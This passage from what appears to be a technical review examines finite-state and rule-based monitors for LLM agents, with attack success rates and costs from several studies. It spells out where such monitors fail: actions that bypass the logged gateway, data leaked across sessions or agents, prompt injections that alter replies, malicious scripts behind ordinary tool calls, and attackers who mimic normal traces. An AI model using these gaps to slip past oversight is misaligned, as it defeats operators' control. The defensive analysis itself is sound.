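| Action outside the logged channel | a program contacts the email service directly | access keys that only the gateway holds |
| Harm spread over several sessions | an agent stores a customer's details in one session and emails them in another | labels and totals that persist between sessions |
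| Harm spread over several agents | one agent reads a confidential file and another sends it out | tracking of data between agents |
| Harm in the reply | an agent gives a user false advice without calling a tool | review of the text |
| Habitual error | every recorded session skips the identity check | a written policy |

### Right order, wrong content

In the clinic that Liu and colleagues simulated, a patient with earache and a patient with foot pain can produce the same trace, which goes from keywords to recommendation to the ear, nose and throat department. That trace is right only for the patient with earache. TraceAegis's language-model check caught 137 to 149 of the 150 triage sessions with this kind of mismatch, depending on the model.

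Liu and colleagues also describe a faulty triage tool that maps "cough" to psychiatry. If the agent follows that recommendation, its next call matches the tool's output, so a rule that compares only those two will pass the session. To catch the error, the check has to compare the call with the patient's own description.

Some harm involves no suspicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues examined the AgentDojo prompt injections that their tool-call monitor missed. In 82% of these cases, the agent made no malicious call, and the planted text had other effects, such as distracting the agent from its task or changing its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values. An operator worried about what the agent tells users therefore needs to check its replies separately.

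### Harm in the total, or in the combination

Dang gives the example of an agent that reads tickets 100 times using only permitted transitions. He recommends limiting how often a session can repeat a loop and watching for unusual volume. A limit on calls may not be enough, though, because a query that returns 500 customer records still counts as one call. If the concern is bulk reading, the limit should apply to the number of records returned.

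Totals can't reveal every problem that spans several sessions. Suppose the support agent updates a customer's file and mistakenly saves its summary in the knowledge base. In a later session it searches the knowledge base, finds the summary and emails it to a different customer. Both sessions match recorded patterns. The first is a file update with three calls, and the second is a ticket reply with five. Neither trace shows the connection, because the data passed through the knowledge base. To catch this, the monitor would have to label the stored text as customer data and keep the label for later sessions.

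The same thing can happen between two agents. An agent that is allowed to read confidential files passes a summary to an agent that normally writes emails, and each agent's own finite-state model accepts its part. Rules in Xiao and colleagues' language can test whether one agent has read data written by another, so an operator could require approval before the second agent sends anything. Dang leaves systems with many agents to future work.

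### Actions the trace doesn't show

Giving each shell command its own symbol still doesn't reveal what a script does. In a red-team exercise reported by Liu and colleagues, one type of attack left the code-running step in its usual place but replaced the code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis could detect the change because the gateway log included the tool's input. If a log contains only a script's file name, the operator has to restrict the sandbox, for instance by listing the addresses it may contact.

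Other actions never reach the monitor. Dang's threat model excludes requests that bypass the gateway, and Xiao and colleagues assume that the agent's software reports every event faithfully. These assumptions are reasonable for a paper, but an operator has to ensure that they hold. One way is to keep access keys at the gateway, so that direct requests from the agent's environment fail. Comparing the gateway's log with the logs of the services behind it also helps. If the email provider's log lists 212 messages and the gateway's lists 210, two messages bypassed the gateway.

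### What finite memory can't count

Suppose a company requires one approval for every payment, and approvals can pile up before the agent pays. Payments must never outnumber approvals during the session. If the number of waiting approvals has no limit, no finite-state model can enforce this rule exactly.

A model with n states that accepts any number of approvals followed by the same number of payments must also accept some sessions with unapproved payments. Sessions can begin with 0, 1, 2, …, n approvals. There are n + 1 of these beginnings but only n states, so two of them, with i and j approvals (i < j), must lead to the same state. The model accepts j payments after j approvals, so it also accepts j payments after i approvals, and j − i of those payments have no approval. Adding states only raises the number of approvals at which this happens.

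A single counter c solves the problem, and the model then needs only one state:

- c starts at 0.
- `approve` adds 1 to c.
- `pay` can run only if c > 0, and it subtracts 1.

| Call | `approve` | `approve` | `pay` | `pay` | `pay` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | blocked |

This is the smallest extension that works, in that it adds only one number to the model. The counter c must have no maximum, because otherwise the model and counter together would have finitely many states and the argument above would apply again.

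Xiao and colleagues' counters could enforce the payment rule too. At each call, the monitor compares each counter with its limit and passes only "true" or "false" to the finite-state model. The published tests compare one quantity with a fixed number, so the operator would track approvals minus payments and require the difference to stay at or above zero.

Real sessions have a maximum length. If the limit is 300 calls, at most 300 approvals can be waiting, so a model with 301 working states could enforce the rule. But a learning program would find those states only if the recordings contained every possible number of waiting approvals, so the counter is still much easier.

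A counter also doesn't record what each approval was for. If a manager approves a payment of 20 to one customer and the agent pays 2,000 to another, c drops from 1 to 0 and the payment goes through. To prevent this, the monitor has to store the recipient and amount of each approval, look for a match when the agent pays, and then delete the entry.

### When an agent resembles a finite-state system

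How much memory an agent has also affects how well a finite-state model can describe it. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, classify agents by what they can store between steps:

| Memory between steps | What can describe the possible traces exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | a finite-state model | a rule-based workflow with a fixed set of steps |
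| A stack, where only the newest item is accessible | a finite-state model with a stack | a manager agent that delegates nested subtasks |
| Unlimited storage that the agent can read and rewrite | in general, only a full computer program | an agent that keeps writing files and rereading them |

The paper's example is an agent that must book a flight to London for under $500. If the agent stores only a destination, a date, a budget and a confirmation, each with a limited set of values, a finite-state model is enough. If it can interrupt the booking to check a calendar, interrupt that subtask for another, and so on to any depth, it needs a stack. If it collects notes from every search and rereads them freely, it belongs in the last row. The payment counter is a simple stack in which all the items are identical.

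An agent's class depends on how developers configure it, so two agents built with the same framework can belong to different classes. Even a common loop of reasoning and tool calls counts as finite-state if the agent rereads only a fixed window of its history.

By this standard, any agent with a limited context window and no outside storage is finite-state, but that is little evidence that a small model describes it well. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 200,000-token window has 10^1,000,000 possible full contexts, while the finite-state models in the experiments had between 7 and 1,120 states.

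Dang cites the paper as support for applying sequence-based intrusion detection to agents. But its proof for finite-state agents requires that two situations share a state only if they allow the same next steps, and a state made of recent tool names doesn't guarantee this. The support agent's last-call model fails the test. According to its transition probabilities, the chance that a session opens a customer's record, writes a summary and sends an email is:

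0.10 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.09

The model therefore predicts nine such sessions in every 100, although the recordings contain none. Koohestani and colleagues warn that coarse states can make paths look likely when the real system never takes them. They propose splitting states that combine different situations, which here means adding one earlier call to the state.

Groups of agents are harder to describe than single agents. If each agent is finite-state, the group is too, but the numbers of states multiply, so three agents with 25 states each can have up to 15,625 combined states. If the agents share unlimited storage, the group belongs in the last row of the table, even if each agent alone belongs in the first.

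An operator can still monitor an agent with unlimited storage, because checking a rule such as "no email after opening a customer's record" takes only a few states, however much the agent remembers. But the operator can't build an exact finite-state baseline for such an agent, and has no general method for proving that it can never reach an unsafe state. Limiting the agent's steps or storage makes both possible in principle. Koohestani and colleagues present a theory and a worked example but don't test them on recorded sessions, so the paper doesn't show how many deployed agents fall into each class.

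### Weaker detection for open-ended agents

Dang tested Praetor on two agents whose tasks vary more than those in structured workflows. The travel planner has 32 tools and the research agent has 64. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack category | Three structured workflows | Travel planner | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 2.0 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
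| Indirect prompt injection | 4.0 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| Multi-step data theft | 0.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Tool poisoning | 3.0 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Memory manipulation | 2.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Average | 2.2 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against the travel planner and 12.6% against the research agent, about four and six times the rate in structured workflows. Success rates rose in every attack category, including data theft, which had never succeeded in the structured workflows. With 1,000 attempts per category for each agent, chance is unlikely to explain the increases unless many attempts were near-copies.

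Dang's explanation is that varied behaviour produces a more permissive model. This is plausible, but the published model sizes don't clearly support it. The customer-service and travel models both average about 1.4 transitions per state and the research model averages 1.5, so all three allow nearly the same number of choices at each step. Looser argument guards could account for part of the difference, since varied recordings contain more varied values. Dang doesn't report which check let the successful attacks through.

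The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for these two agents, and false alarms could be the larger problem. Dang trained both models on 500 sessions, as many as in the whole customer-service corpus, but an open-ended agent has many more legitimate sequences. A larger baseline would reduce false alarms but also give attackers more permitted transitions, so the 12.6% may be too optimistic for a version practical for everyday use.

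Dang recommends using Aegis as a second filter for such agents. The combination did well in structured workflows, but he does not report how it did with the travel planner or the research agent.

### Habits and intentions

If the support agent skips an identity check in every recorded session, skipping it becomes part of the baseline. A later session that includes the check deviates from that baseline, so the monitor flags the agent for following the correct procedure. More recordings of the same agent only repeat the error. Occasional errors can also become part of the baseline, since Cho and colleagues' models fit failed runs about as well as successful ones.

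Conformance also doesn't show intent. An employee who asks the agent to open a customer's file to correct an address can produce the same trace as one who is curious about a customer who lives next door. An attacker who imitates normal sessions closely enough can also escape notice.

### What the complementary checks cost

Argument checks, information-flow tracking and review by a language model each cover some of these gaps. Information-flow tracking labels data by its source or sensitivity and tracks those labels as the data moves. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple version that works by matching values. It treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. It blocks any call that would send or change something if the call's target is untrusted and isn't on the task's list of legitimate targets.

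They compared it with published results for other defences on AgentDojo, using gpt-4o as the agent's language model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| Value tracking | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Trained classifier | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that narrows the set of tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |

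Value tracking reduced the number of completed tasks by one and added almost no time. The comparison may overstate its effectiveness, because Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted an attack as stopped at the first block, whereas a live agent might have tried again. The method also loses track of a value once the language model rewrites it. More thorough tracking could follow rewritten data, but Dang points out that it requires deep changes to the agent's software. He adds that tracking confidential data won't stop an agent from deleting a file, since nothing confidential leaves the system.

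Argument checks are nearly as fast. Praetor's text comparison adds about 1.6 milliseconds to calls that contain text. Most of the work is keeping the list of exact-match arguments up to date. Exact matching reduced the share of reworded malicious arguments that got through from 18% to 0.4% when the list was complete, but Dang reports no reduction when it was incomplete.

Review by a language model can catch the widest range of problems, since it can judge whether foot pain belongs in the ear, nose and throat department. It is also the slowest option and can be too strict. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service test, the completion rate with a language-model judge was 24%, and the judge added a median of 1.34 seconds per task, compared with 0.135 seconds for ContrAgent's rules. The share of permitted tasks that succeeded under the judge fell from 68% for procedures with one or two rules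 to 6% for those with ten or more.

The results depend heavily on how the reviewer is set up. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions with safety labels, ContrAgent's rules had an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o. Another system, AgentAuditor, scored higher than ContrAgent by giving a Gemini 2 model access to a memory of earlier cases. In most of the unsafe sessions that the rules missed, the problem was in the meaning of the text, which a language model should help detect.

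If an agent runs 10,000 sessions a day with 45.6 calls per session, a monitor has to check 456,000 calls. Value tracking at 0.16 milliseconds per call would take 73 seconds of computing a day, while a language model at 500 milliseconds per call would take 63 hours. If only 2% of the calls send, pay or delete something, the language model could review just those in about 1.3 hours. That is practical for most operators, but the model may read text that an attacker has written, so it can be misled too. It makes sense to keep applying the fixed rules to irreversible calls even when the model approves them.
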